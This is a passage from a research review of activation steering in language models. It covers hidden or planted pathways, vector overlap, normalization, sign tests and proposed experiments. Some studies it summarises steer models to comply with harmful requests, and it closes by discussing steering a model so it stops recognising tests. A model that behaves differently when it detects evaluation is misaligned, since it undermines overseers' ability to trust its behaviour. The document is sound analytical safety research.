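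The hidden pathway can also cause a change that appears only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues show this by adding a signal from the context and a third possible answer, C. After steering, a signal of 0.8 is enough to change the first example's answer to C. Without steering, the signal would have to be at least 1. Someone who tested the vector only in contexts with a weaker signal would see no problem. Off-target effects that appear on some datasets but not others could arise this way, though the example shows only that this is possible.

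Grant and colleagues offer no general way to recognise a harmful departure from natural activations. They argue that whether a departure is harmful depends on what one wants to claim. A researcher studying how the model normally chooses A should worry about the hidden unit, but a user who only wants the answer A may not care how the network reached it, unless the context changes.

### Planted pathways

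Nobody knows in advance which interventions on a real model use hidden pathways. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) therefore added hidden pathways to four models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5 7B. These pathways stayed inactive on every test prompt unless an intervention pushed the later activations out of their usual range. The models had to choose between "he" and "she" or between "is" and "are". Switching off the added pathways showed which successful interventions had depended on them.

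Distance from natural activations at the point of intervention was a poor way to detect interventions that succeeded through a planted pathway. Liu and Chen scored each detector on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. On the pronoun task, distance to the nearest natural activation scored between 0.21 and 0.46, worse than guessing, because interventions that used a planted pathway tended to be closer to the natural region than those that succeeded by the model's own route. Liu and Chen suggest that a small, ordinary-looking change to the activations is enough to activate a planted pathway, while changing the answer by the model's own route often takes a larger one.

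A test further downstream worked better. It reran each intervention while keeping every later MLP neuron within the range it shows on natural prompts with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. The test scored between 0.82 and 1.00 when the pathway pushed individual neurons out of range. When each neuron stayed in range and only the combination was unusual, the score dropped to between 0.39 and 0.70 on the three larger models. Variants that also compared combinations of neurons with natural ones helped in some cases, but none was reliable in all of them.

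How the direction is found matters too. When Liu and Chen found directions by optimisation in models with detectable planted pathways, 81% to 100% of the successes on the pronoun task came mainly from those pathways. On GPT-2, penalising unnatural activity in later layers during the search cut this share to under 5%.

They then applied the downstream test to the original models with nothing planted. Among the successful interventions that added a difference of means, with coefficients up to 5, at most 0.2% relied heavily on neurons outside their natural range. An ordinary steering vector that changes "he" to "she" therefore seems to work without pushing individual neurons outside that range. This is only partly reassuring, because the same threshold detected at most 2.6% of the planted pathways that used unusual combinations. Liu and Chen also counted only interventions that produced the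 intended word, so we can't tell from their figures whether the strongest interventions fail by activating such pathways.

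## The view that the vector itself carries more than one concept

A steering vector can change unrelated behaviour even if every later layer is linear and every activation stays close to natural ones. It only has to overlap with another direction that the model uses. Suppose that a later component reads how far the activation extends along a direction w of length one, for example to detect harmful requests. After steering, the reading is

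w · (h + αv) = w · h + α (w · v)

so steering changes it by α(w · v). The change begins at the smallest coefficient, grows in a straight line, and reverses when α changes sign. If u is the direction of the intended concept, the side effect is always (w · v)/(u · v) times the intended effect. A smaller coefficient shrinks both by the same factor, so it doesn't make the steering any cleaner.

### How large the overlaps are

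Two random directions in d dimensions typically have a cosine of about 1/√d, positive or negative. In the 4,096 dimensions of Llama 2 7B, this is 1/64, or about 0.016. In a smaller Llama model, Ghasemi and colleagues measured a cosine of 0.46 between the casual and empathetic vectors, more than 25 times as large.

A push of length 20 changes the reading by 0.3 if the cosine is 0.016 and by 9.2 if the cosine is 0.46. If activations have norm 40 and vary equally in every direction, a typical reading is about 0.6, so the first change is half the size of a typical reading and the second is about 15 times the size.

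Some chance overlaps will be larger than 0.016 because a model has so many directions. Among 12 million random directions, roughly the number of active features in the largest autoencoder for Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest cosine with a given vector would be about 0.08. That is far below the cosine for related tones, so the worst side effects probably come from overlaps that aren't due to chance.

Steering against hallucination moved political answers in opposite directions in Gemma and Llama. Layer normalization could not explain this, but overlap can, as long as w · v has opposite signs in the two models. However, one could attribute almost any side effect to some overlap after the fact, so the explanation is useful only if one can measure the overlap or find its source.

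### Accidental differences between the examples

A difference of means contains everything that differs on average between the two sets of examples. Suppose that 60% of the examples with a concept are long, compared with 40% of the others. If the concept shifts an activation by k and length shifts it by m, the vector is

v = k + 0.2m

Steering adds a fifth of the natural difference between long and short texts at α = 1, and all of it at α = 5. Collecting more examples from the same source wouldn't help, because the 20-point gap would remain.

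Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, made a vector for unsafe answers by comparing the most harmful examples with the safe ones in PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection of prompts and responses with safety ratings. Part of the vector was related to refusal, which is nearly the opposite of the intended behaviour. A harmful request probably activates refusal directions in a chat model even when the response in the dataset complies.

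To break the vector into components, they paired each token's activation from the unsafe examples with the most similar activation from the safe ones and subtracted one from the other. Similar activations often belong to the same word, so the subtraction mostly leaves differences in context. They then trained a small sparse autoencoder on these differences, steered with each of its directions, and had a language model describe what changed. Removing the refusal-related directions from the original vector changed the model's behaviour in a targeted way.

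This is good evidence that a difference of means can contain several separable behaviours. Hiramatsu and colleagues kept only directions whose descriptions matched their effects and fitted the dataset, so the rest of the vector may not separate as cleanly.

A cruder approach is to steer one coordinate at a time. In *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, Feng, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this on one attention head of Llama 2 7B Chat, using yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ dataset. Accuracy was 70.52% without steering and 73.70% with the better of two methods that steer the whole head. Changing only one of the head's 128 coordinates gave 74.53%, but changing some of the others reduced accuracy.

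Feng and colleagues explain this with the weight matrix that processes the head's output. Each coordinate multiplies one column of the matrix, and each column makes different tokens more likely. The best coordinate made "yes" more likely. A general push towards "yes" can raise accuracy only if the model was answering "no" too often, so the gain may come from correcting that bias. Part of the gain would also be luck, since this was the best of the 32 coordinates they tried. Still, some coordinates helped and others did harm, which fits the idea that a steering vector combines several effects.

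### Concepts that occur together

Better examples can remove an accidental difference in length, but not an overlap that the model learned from its training text. For example, the model may have learned to associate opposition to abortion with opposition to immigration.

One can subtract the overlap from the vector, but this also weakens its effect on the intended concept. If the vector u for the intended concept and the vector w for the protected behaviour have length one and cosine c, removing the part of u that lies along w leaves u − cw, whose component along u is 1 − c². With c = 0.46, that component is 21% smaller than before. This may be acceptable for one protected behaviour, but each further direction can reduce the component more, and protecting 4,096 independent directions in Llama 2 7B would remove the vector entirely.

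Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, therefore look for the least harmful compromise. If steering moves the activation from h to x, the reading along another direction f changes by f · (x − h). They define collateral damage as the average of the squared change over all such directions:

damage = (x − h)ᵀ Σ (x − h)

where Σ is the average of f fᵀ. Steps of equal length can do unequal damage because the directions are not spread evenly. Suppose nine out of ten features lie along one axis and the tenth lies along another, at right angles to it. A step of length 1 along the first axis changes nine readings, for an average squared change of 0.9. The same step along the second axis changes only one, for an average of 0.1.

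Nobody can list all of a model's features, so Nguyen and colleagues estimate Σ by averaging h hᵀ over activations from ordinary text. This gives more weight to directions in which activations are often large. Their method, COAST, searches for the least damaging point that keeps the activation's original length and has a chosen cosine with the target direction. If damage depends only on the length of the step, that point is found by rotating the activation straight towards the target, a method known as Slerp.

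They tested COAST on four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, steering them to comply with harmful requests while measuring accuracy on six small benchmarks. Plain addition lost 10% to 20% of accuracy on Gemma 2 9B when it reached a success rate of 30% to 40%. COAST was up to 20% more accurate than addition at the same success rate. But it barely differed from Slerp, as these averages over all steering angles show:

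| Model | Success (%): Slerp | Success (%): COAST | Accuracy (%): Slerp | Accuracy (%): COAST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51.7 | 52.1 | 66.0 | 65.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 52.7 | 54.8 | 60.1 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.6 | 6.9 | 71.4 | 71.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 19.3 | 19.5 | 71.9 | 72.2 |

Most of COAST's advantage over addition must therefore come from what it shares with Slerp, which ignores Σ. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that COAST sometimes performs slightly worse because its search steps are too large. Another possibility is that Σ is a poor guide to what matters.

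They also found that collateral damage predicted lower accuracy on all six benchmarks, with correlations stronger than −0.9 on Qwen2.5 14B. However, they varied the steering strength, and damage grows with the square of the step length in any direction, so step length alone might have predicted accuracy almost as well. Comparing steps of equal length in different directions would be a better test of Σ.

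Such a test would also help to choose between this view and the previous one, because they favour nearly opposite directions. COAST avoids directions in which natural activations are large, since a step there disturbs many features. But if natural activations also vary widely in those directions, a step along them is the least likely to take an activation outside its natural region.

### What activates a feature and what it causes

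A sparse-autoencoder feature doesn't come from comparing two sets of examples, so it avoids accidental differences between them. Its label can still mislead, because the label describes the texts that activate the encoder, while steering adds the decoder's direction.

Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, examined features of Llama 3.1 8B that another language model had labelled. One feature at layer 29 had the label "references to coffee", but it responded to the token "coff", including in "coffin". They gave Llama the start of a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral. Without steering, it continued with "coffin". When they suppressed the feature, it used alternatives such as "casket" instead.

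Here the activation and the effect agree, and only the label is wrong. Coffee is a much more common topic than coffins, so a labeller that reads a sample of activating texts could easily miss the difference. Someone who trusted the label would see the missing coffins as a strange side effect, although the feature affected both words in the same way.

Other features had effects that didn't match what activated them. When Ronge and colleagues turned up a feature that responded to racing pigeons, the model named the American robin as an example of a bird, and it gave the same answer at coefficients of 2, 5 and 10. A tennis feature changed the model's favourite sport from baseball to soccer at a coefficient of 1, and to tennis only at 2. Competition between tokens could explain why soccer appeared first, if the vector raises the score for soccer a little and the score for tennis a lot. But these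 are single outputs with a fixed random seed, so they show that mismatches occur, not how common they are.

Labels may not distinguish features within the same layer. Ronge and colleagues found five coffee features at layer 18, chose ten words to suit each label, and compared the features' responses to them. The matching feature responded most strongly for only two of the five word lists.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the mismatch more systematically in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 100 random features from each layer. They passed each feature's direction through the final normalization and output matrix to find its top tokens, then computed two scores:

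- **Input score:** the share of the tokens that most strongly activate the feature that are also among its top tokens.
- **Output score:** how much more likely the best-placed of its top tokens becomes when they turn the feature up after the words "In my experience,". The score also takes the token's rank into account.

Few features had both high input scores and high output scores. Features in the first half of the network mostly had high input scores and near-zero output scores, and those in the last third had the reverse. Features in the middle, where most people steer, tended to score low on both.

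A feature for the word "primary" at layer 8 shows how recognising a word can differ from producing it. Its input score was 0.82 and its output score was almost zero. Steering with the feature at high strength made the model write "school" over and over, as if the previous word had been "primary". The feature marks the word at the current position, and later layers use it to predict the next word.

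When Arad and colleagues kept only features with an output score of at least 0.1, the steering score on AxBench rose from 0.29 to 0.55 at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and from 0.39 to 0.47 at layer 31. They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but they are comparing their filtered features with the lower scores AxBench had reported for autoencoders. Compared with their own unfiltered features, the gains are about 1.9-fold and 1.2-fold. Prompting still scored much higher, at about 1.07.

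A feature can have effects that its output tokens don't show. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) describes features that change what a position attends to, or how strongly later positions attend to it. Such a feature may not match any recognisable token on the input or output side. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) recommends comparing a feature's effects across contexts, since they can be consistent for one feature and scattered for another.

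Vectors made from examples have the same problem. Billa measured how well the model's output matrix could recover a concept from the activations at each layer. That measure predicted how much steering raised the target token's probability, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.90. A vector that perfectly separates two sets of examples can still point mostly at unrelated tokens, which makes its effects hard to predict.

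### When the examples disagree

A difference-of-means steering vector is an average of individual activation differences, and researchers can check how well these agree before steering. Braun did this for 36 behaviours on Llama 2 7B Chat. Steering had the reverse effect on 3% to 50% of the questions, depending on the behaviour.

Braun measured agreement as the average cosine similarity between the individual differences and the final vector. Behaviours with higher agreement had larger average effects and fewer questions on which the vector had the opposite of its intended effect. For the six least steerable behaviours, the differences pointed in widely scattered directions, some at right angles to the vector.

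A second predictor was how well the vector separates the two sets of examples. Braun projected all the activations onto the line through the two averages and computed

d′ = |mean₊ − mean₋| / √(½(variance₊ + variance₋))

Behaviours with a larger d′ were also easier to steer. When the two groups overlap heavily on this line, an activation's position is a poor indicator of which behaviour it represents, so moving it along the line has a less predictable effect.

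Low agreement also makes the vector shorter, because opposed differences cancel in the average. The differences were about twice as long as the vector for the most steerable behaviours, and more than four times as long for the least steerable. If all the differences have equal length, their average cosine with the vector is the inverse of this ratio, so about 0.5 for the most steerable behaviours and below 0.25 for the least steerable. A typical difference is therefore about 60° away from the vector even for the most steerable behaviours.

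Cancellation is sometimes useful. Suppose half of the differences are (1, 3) and the other half are (1, −3). They average to (1, 0), which removes the irrelevant second component and keeps what all the examples share. But if three quarters are (1, 0) and one quarter are (−1, 0), the average is (0.5, 0), which is the wrong direction for a quarter of the examples. Agreement is higher in the second case (0.5 compared with 0.32), so it can't be used to distinguish useful cancellation from harmful. The separation d′ can be used for this, because if the activations differ in no other way, it is infinite in the first case and about 1.2 in the second.

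The answer itself probably accounts for much of what cancels in Braun's data. The two runs in a pair differ only in the final letter or word, so some differences contain "B minus A" and others "A minus B". Braun also tried prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour through instructions, with no answer filled in. Vectors built from these prompts didn't steer any better, even though the agreement was much higher. For most behaviours, ten pairs were enough to get a cosine above 0.95 with the full vector.

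High agreement among the differences therefore doesn't show that they capture the behaviour, because the same pair of instructions produces a similar difference every time whether or not it does. Braun tested all the vectors on the same plain questions, which may have favoured those made with a filled-in answer. The seven prompt types gave vectors with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, but behaviours that were easy to steer with one type were mostly easy to steer with the others.

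Braun concludes from this that the problem lies in how the model represents the behaviour, and that one constant vector is too simple for some behaviours. That seems plausible, though the evidence is a set of correlations from one older model. Braun points out that agreement and steerability could both result from a coherent linear representation without one causing the other. Trained linear classifiers fully separated the examples even for the less steerable behaviours. This is weak evidence that a better single direction exists, because a plane can almost always separate 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions, whatever their labels, and Braun measured the separation on the same points used for training.

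### Why a constant slope can't produce a peak

Overlap can make a vector have the opposite of its intended effect on some multiple-choice questions. Suppose each unit of α raises the wanted answer's lead by 1 point but also favours B over A by 2 points. The lead then grows by 3 points when B is the wanted answer and shrinks by 1 point when A is. This could account for some of the answer-letter bias that Tan and colleagues found. In general, though, a fixed w gives the same change on every input, so other reversals require later layers to respond to different directions on different inputs.

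The effect on the target is even harder to reverse. Adding αv changes the reading along the intended direction u by α(u · v), so a change that is positive at α = 1 keeps growing in proportion to α. A mixed vector may have a weak or wrong effect, but mixing alone can't explain why the right effect would appear at a moderate coefficient and disappear at a high one. That requires a nonlinear step, such as the softmax. If the vector favours full stops more strongly than the concept's own words, the softmax can make those words more likely at a moderate coefficient and less likely at a high one.

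Overlap also can't explain damage in both directions. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that in every model they tested, the loss on web text rose whether they added or subtracted the vector. If adding the vector harmed the text through an overlap, subtracting it should have improved the text by the same amount.

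## Experiments that separate the explanations

All five explanations are consistent with results that improve at moderate coefficients and get worse at high ones, so researchers can't distinguish them by finding that pattern again. Their predictions differ more when a researcher changes one part of the procedure. The predictions below follow from a simple version of each explanation, and more than one explanation could be right.

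| Change | Competition between tokens | Length and normalization | Non-linear later layers | Leaving natural activations | Mixed vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the norm after adding | No change | Later blocks count for more, but the original content stays diluted | Little change | Helps if length made the activation unnatural | No change |
| Remove or freeze normalization | Peaks remain | Dilution disappears | Peaks and sudden switches remain | Damage remains | Side effects remain |
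| Set the strength per token | Helps, since words peak at different strengths in different contexts | Helps where norms differ between tokens | Helps if each token stops inside a plateau | Helps if each token stays near the region | Side effects keep pace with the intended effect |
| Follow a curved path | Helps only if it changes which words gain | No help at an equal angle | Jumps remain at boundaries | Helps a lot | Helps only if local directions are cleaner |
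| Clean the vector | Peaks move | No help at equal length | Helps if the removed part set off a response | Little help | Fewer side effects at every strength |
| Reverse the sign | Other words win | Similar damage | No general rule | Similar damage if the region extends equally far both ways | Side effects reverse |

Some of these changes do little to separate the explanations. Four of the five views predict that using a separate strength for each token will help, so its success is weak evidence for any one of them. Luo and colleagues cleaned the vector by removing the part that redirected attention. This greatly reduced the damage, but the result supports both the mixed-vector view and the view that later layers respond non-linearly. The changes to length, normalization and sign are more informative.

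### Does length do the damage?

Ordinary steering changes both the direction of an activation and its length. Aparin and Gaintseva (2026), in *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, varied the two separately. They write a steered activation as

y = ‖y‖ (γ u + √(1 − γ²) e)

where u is the steering vector scaled to length one, and e is the direction of everything in the original activation at right angles to it. The concept score γ is the cosine between the steered activation and u, so it sets the angle, while ‖y‖ sets the length.

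The experiments used seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters, tested on TruthfulQA for truthfulness, CivilComments for toxicity, and SST-2 and IMDB for sentiment. Each vector was the difference between mean activations over 256 pairs of examples, and was added three quarters of the way through the network. The measures of damage were perplexity on 200 Wikipedia passages and accuracy on 300 MMLU questions.

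They first trained linear classifiers to detect each concept from the full activation, from the activation scaled to length one, and from the length alone. Removing the length changed accuracy by at most 0.9 percentage points. Classifiers given only the length were 45% to 58% accurate, close to guessing. This held even in Gemma, where the length at the last prompt token varied by about 53% of its average, compared with 6% to 9% in the other models. The result is unsurprising in networks that divide out the length before each block, but it confirms that the activation's direction encodes these concepts.

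Aparin and Gaintseva then compared six ways of steering:

| Method | Push or angle | Length afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | Same push for every token | Changes |
| Addition with length restored | Same push for every token | Original |
| Matched addition | Own coefficient for each token, chosen to reach γ | Changes |
| Rotation to a target | Every token reaches γ | Original |
| Rotation by a fixed angle | Every token turns equally far | Original |
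| Rotation with scaling | Every token reaches γ | Original length times β |

Restoring the activation's original length after plain addition changed little. Doing so keeps the activation's direction and changes only how much the later blocks' additions count, so it should have helped noticeably if dilution of those additions were the main cause of the damage. This is a weak test for steering in the middle of a network, because only a quarter of the layers remained after the vector was added.

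For any given token, matched addition and rotation to a target also produce activations that point in the same direction and differ only in length. Rotation preserves the length exactly, while matched addition multiplies the length of an activation that starts at right angles to the vector by 1/√(1 − γ²), which is 1.15 at γ = 0.5 and 1.40 at γ = 0.7. The two methods performed about equally at small γ, but at large γ rotation had much higher perplexity and lower MMLU accuracy. If extra length did the damage, matched addition would be expected to perform worse than rotation.

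Rotation with scaling tests this most directly because it multiplies the length by a chosen factor β without changing the angle. The next table gives perplexity as a multiple of the unsteered model's, and the change in the target behaviour in percentage points.

| γ | Perplexity, β = 0.9 | β = 1.0 | β = 1.1 | β = 1.2 | Target change, β = 1.0 | Target change, β = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
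| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 | +6.7 | +7.3 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 | +3.5 | +4.8 |

At γ = 0.7, making the activation 20% longer cut perplexity by a factor of about 1.8 in all 70 runs. The model was still broken, with 84 times its normal perplexity, so the effect has limited practical use. At γ = 0.3, where most of the gain in the target behaviour has already appeared, length hardly matters.

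Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation has more capacity to hold the context alongside the concept. This is hard to reconcile with layer normalization, which removes the extra 20% of length before the next block computes its output. That output is then about a sixth smaller relative to the longer activation. If this lowers perplexity, the later blocks were probably adding something harmful in response to the steered activation. That would fit the view that later layers respond badly, whether because they are non-linear or because the input is unnatural.

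The target behaviour also rises and then falls when the activation's length stays fixed. With β = 1.0, the gain rises from 1.6 points to 6.7, then falls to 3.5. A peak can therefore occur without the activation growing longer. The fall could still come from broken text, because the scores on three of the four datasets depend on what the model writes.

Restoring the activation's length does not remove the dilution of its original content, which depends on the angle. At γ = 0.7, an activation that started at right angles to the vector keeps 71% of its original content after normalization. In the earlier calculation for the final layer, this cut a right word's lead over a wrong one from 5 points to 3.5, lowering its probability from about 99% to 97%. A 152-fold rise in perplexity means that the average token's log-probability falls by about 5. Dilution at one normalization step is far too weak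 to cause that fall alone, so the vector must also directly raise the scores of wrong words relative to right ones or cause harmful changes in the output of later blocks.

Length made a large difference between matched addition and rotation, but hardly any between plain addition and the version with its length restored. The two pairs spread the steering over tokens differently. Matched addition and rotation bring every token to the same angle, while the fixed push in the other pair turns short activations further than long ones. This spread matters even when both methods preserve length. When Aparin and Gaintseva matched the average γ, rotation by a fixed angle had much higher perplexity at high strengths than addition with its length restored. But this doesn't explain why length should matter more when every token is brought to the same angle.

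### Equal steps in different directions

Aparin and Gaintseva also held both the length and the concept score fixed, and turned only the remaining content, e, towards some other direction. A turn of 0.1 radians (about 6°) raised perplexity by 5% to 6%, and one of 0.2 radians raised it by 22% to 23%. The damage depended on the direction:

| Direction of the turn | Perplexity after −0.2 radians | After +0.2 radians |
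|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.15 | 1.21 |
| High-variance | 1.43 | 1.32 |
| Concept vector from another dataset | 1.20 | 1.23 |

These figures are multiples of the perplexity without the extra turn. If the harm comes from leaving the region of natural activations, a step in a high-variance direction should do the least damage. If it comes from disturbing other features, as Nguyen and colleagues assume in COAST, such a step should do the most. High-variance directions did the most damage here, which favours the second explanation, but the averages cover only two to four runs for each type of direction.

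The experiments cover one layer per model, and most used a single random seed. Other layers may respond differently to length, particularly earlier ones, which have more blocks after them. The four datasets cover only truthfulness, toxicity and sentiment, which are simpler than many of the personas and safety behaviours that researchers steer.

### Is normalization necessary?

Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues removed layer normalization from all four sizes of GPT-2 (*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, 2025). At each normalization step, they divided by a fixed average instead of the activation's own size, which makes the step linear. Changing every step at once ruins the model, so they changed one at a time and fine-tuned in between. For GPT-2 Large, the final loss on web text was only 0.014 higher than for a copy that kept layer normalization and had the same amount of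 fine-tuning.

The experiment that traced GPT-2 Large's activation plateaus to its MLPs gave almost the same curves when the same researchers repeated it on this version without layer normalization, so plateaus don't require layer normalization.

They add that this doesn't rule out a role for normalization in ordinary models. The altered model was first trained with normalization, and a model trained without it from the start might have developed differently. During fine-tuning, the MLPs may also have taken over some of what normalization did. In the original model, the activation gets shorter near the boundary between plateaus. A step of the same size changes the direction of a shorter vector more, so normalization is more sensitive there and could sharpen the boundary.

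Another test by Baroni and colleagues provides evidence against the normalization explanation. When researchers replace one activation with another, they often use the local slope to predict how the output will change. These predictions can be poor, and removing normalization from GPT-2 Small did not improve them, so other non-linear parts of the network are probably responsible.

Normalization still changes the size of many effects. In the original GPT-2 Small, Baroni and colleagues estimated each attention head's direct contribution to the output while treating the final normalization factor as a constant. Their estimates were off by about 49% on average. Sinii and colleagues also found a normalization step that limited what a steering vector could do. The plateau experiment moves between two natural activations, so it doesn't test whether normalization contributes to the damage from adding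 a very large vector.

### A curved path at an early layer

Wurgaft and colleagues moved an activation along a curve through the seven weekdays at layer 28 of 32 in Llama 3.1 8B, and the output changed smoothly. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, followed the same kind of curve at layer 2 of the same model. The output barely changed near each weekday and changed quickly between them. This stepwise pattern also appeared with the original prompts, and the contrast between slow and quick change grew as the activation passed through more layers.

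Sudden changes therefore still occurred along the curve when many layers remained, as expected if non-linear later layers cause them. But the curve may also leave the region of natural activations. Gupta and colleagues collected nearly 50,000 excerpts of web text ending in a weekday. After they subtracted the shift that each context adds to all seven days, the activations formed seven clusters with little between them. The typical spread within a day was 0.23 times the radius of the ring, while neighbouring days were 0.90 times the radius apart. Both explanations can therefore account for the sudden changes.

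The researchers also tested whether the gaps between days on the ring have meaning. Moving the activation halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of a time of day by less than 0.02 hours, while an equally large push in another direction changed it by one to two hours. When a sentence left it unclear which of two days was meant, its activation moved towards the centre of the ring but stayed in line with one of the days, rather than falling in the gap between them. Natural activations therefore occur inside the ring, which makes a straight path through it seem slightly less unnatural than the circle example suggests.

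Weekdays may be a special case because there are only seven, with nothing between them. Part of the pattern also came from the scores of the weekday names themselves, though a weaker version remained after Gupta and colleagues excluded them. A continuous concept such as colour would better test whether curved paths help.

### Reversing the sign

A researcher who has tested both positive and negative coefficients can split any response curve into a part that reverses with the sign and a part that doesn't. Let F(α) be the measured quantity. Then

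F(α) − F(0) = O(α) + E(α)

O(α) = ½ [F(α) − F(−α)]

E(α) = ½ [F(α) + F(−α)] − F(0)

The odd part, O, changes sign when α does, and the even part, E, stays the same. Suppose accuracy is 80% without steering, 62% at α = 4 and 74% at α = −4. The odd part at α = 4 is −6 points and the even part is −12 points, which add up to the 18-point loss.

Overlap changes a linear reading in proportion to α, so its effect is entirely odd. General breakdown, where any large push in either direction damages the model, is entirely even. For small coefficients, the second-order expansion used earlier gives

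O(α) ≈ α g·v

E(α) ≈ ½ α² v·Hv

so doubling α should double the odd part and quadruple the even part. This gives a second check on whether the split is meaningful.

Anthropic's study of 29 features seems to contain both kinds of failure. The age bias score rose 13% between steering factors of −5 and 5. That difference reflects only the odd part of the effect, which reverses when the factor changes sign. Knowledge scores fell at large factors of either sign, so much of that damage is even, meaning it is the same for both signs. A remedy for one kind of failure may not fix the other.

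The first-order part of the test can predict a good deal when strength is limited. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* examines 14 directions, ranging from one that a classifier uses to detect a concept to the ordinary difference of means. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compares them at the strength where each reaches the same fixed side effect. It predicts each direction's effect, relative to that of the difference of means, as

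(ratio of the two strengths) × (cosine between the two directions)

For example, a direction with a cosine of 0.4 that allows 1.4 times the push should have 56% of the effect. In all six cases, the predictions matched the shape of the measured curve, with correlations between 0.91 and 1.00. They were consistently too low for Gemma, where much of the difference of means neither detects nor steers the concept. The method also uses measured side effects as inputs, so it cannot explain why they occur.

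### Where the sign test misleads

An effect that is linear in log-odds can look like general breakdown when it is measured in percentages. Suppose a model gives the right answer with a probability of 90%, and each unit of α adds 1 to the log-odds. The probability is then 98.5% at α = 2 and 55% at α = −2. The average is about 77%, so the test shows an even (sign-independent) loss of 13 points. Measuring the effect in log-odds avoids this problem when the model chooses between two answers.

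Averaging over questions causes a similar error. Suppose the right answer is A on half of a test's questions and B on the other half, and the model gets them all right. If a vector pushes strongly towards B, the model gets every A question wrong, and with the vector reversed it gets every B question wrong. Accuracy falls from 100% to 50% in both directions because of a simple overlap. The loss on ordinary text can also rise in both directions when the vector shifts probability between words. The U-shaped loss curves that Taimeskhanov and colleagues found are therefore weaker evidence against overlap than they appear. The remedy is to split each question's log-odds before averaging and to look at the spread too, since opposite effects can cancel.

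A non-linear response can also look like overlap. A unit that computes ReLU(x − 1) and starts at x = 0 outputs 1 after a push of 2 and 0 after a push of −2. The test splits this response into an odd part of 0.5 and an even part of 0.5, although a single threshold produced both. Similarly, an activation near one edge of the natural region may leave it after a small push in one direction but only after a much larger push in the other.

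An odd effect, one that reverses when the vector's sign is reversed, doesn't prove that the vector is at fault. Torop and colleagues describe inverted vectors, which suppress the concept they detect. The effects of these vectors are mostly odd, but the reversal happens somewhere after the steering layer. Torop and colleagues use the responses of later attention heads to decide which vectors need their sign reversed, without generating any text. This improved an existing steering method in 27 of 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%. An odd part is therefore evidence of a roughly linear response, which may come from the vector or from the layers after it. Comparing the measured slope with the overlap at the steering layer would help to distinguish these two sources.

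### Decisive experiments that are still missing

The most useful next experiment would be a full sweep of coefficients with the normalization factors frozen at their unsteered values. No one seems to have published this. Cheng and colleagues came closest when they froze the attention weights, but they let normalization change and measured only the effect on refusal.

To freeze the factors, a researcher would run a steered and an unsteered copy of the model on the same tokens. At every normalization step after the vector goes in, the steered copy would divide by the number from the unsteered copy. The reverse experiment would run the model without the vector but with the factors from the steered copy. Together with ordinary runs, this gives four conditions. For a vector at right angles to the activation and a relative strength of 1, the first block after steering would receive:

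| Condition | Original content | Concept |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 1 | 0 |
| Ordinary steering | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Vector with unsteered factors | 1 | 1 |
| No vector, steered factors | 0.71 | 0 |

If the last condition reproduced most of the damage, dilution would be the cause, because the vector is absent. If it did little harm, the vector's own effects would be the more likely cause. The third condition is harder to interpret. It preserves the original content, but the input is 1.41 times its normal length, and about 4.1 times at a relative strength of 4. Improvement under this condition would be evidence against the other explanations, but further damage could come from the oversized input.

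Researchers could run a version of this experiment with less compute by steering the GPT-2 models from which Baroni and colleagues removed normalization. Taimeskhanov and colleagues argue that the loss levels off at very large coefficients because of normalization, so it should behave differently in these models. The models are old and have been fine-tuned, but they are public and small enough to test at many closely spaced coefficients.

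Another experiment would separate the effect of distance from that of direction. A researcher would compare several pushes that have the same relative strength, the same angle to the target direction, and similar overlaps with known features, but that move activations to different distances from natural ones. If damage increased with distance, that would be much better evidence for the fourth view than a curve fitted to the decline. Aparin and Gaintseva's test already holds length and concept score fixed, so adapting it would require only a measure of distance and many more runs.

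Another useful test is to freeze the attention or MLP outputs at their unsteered values and measure the damage to knowledge, fluency and untargeted behaviours. Existing experiments of this kind mostly test which blocks carry the intended effect, but other blocks may cause the harm. In all these tests, the strength should be set relative to the norm of each token's activation, as in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, because raw coefficients can mislead. With raw coefficients, larger Qwen3 models seemed steadily easier to steer in *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), but the paper attributes this trend to how it measured the effect.

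## How to test an intervention before relying on it

None of the five explanations can yet predict whether a particular vector at a particular strength will help or do harm, so anyone who wants to rely on a vector has to test it. The order of the tests matters. For example, measuring side effects is pointless at a coefficient that makes the model produce gibberish.

### State the claim and the strength

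Suppose a company wants to use a vector to make its customer assistant flatter people less. Before it sees any results, it should write down a claim specific enough to test. For example, the claim could be that, at a given layer and strength, flattering replies fall from 30% to 10% or less while accuracy on product questions falls by no more than 3 percentage points. Otherwise the company can pick whichever measure came out well, and it has no agreed point at which a side effect counts as a failure.

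Showing why a model's behaviour changed takes more evidence than showing that it changed. For example, some developers steer a model to stop it recognising tests, then treat its behaviour as a sign of what it would do in real use. This inference is valid only if the vector changes the model's recognition of tests and hardly anything else, which developers can't establish by counting good and bad replies.

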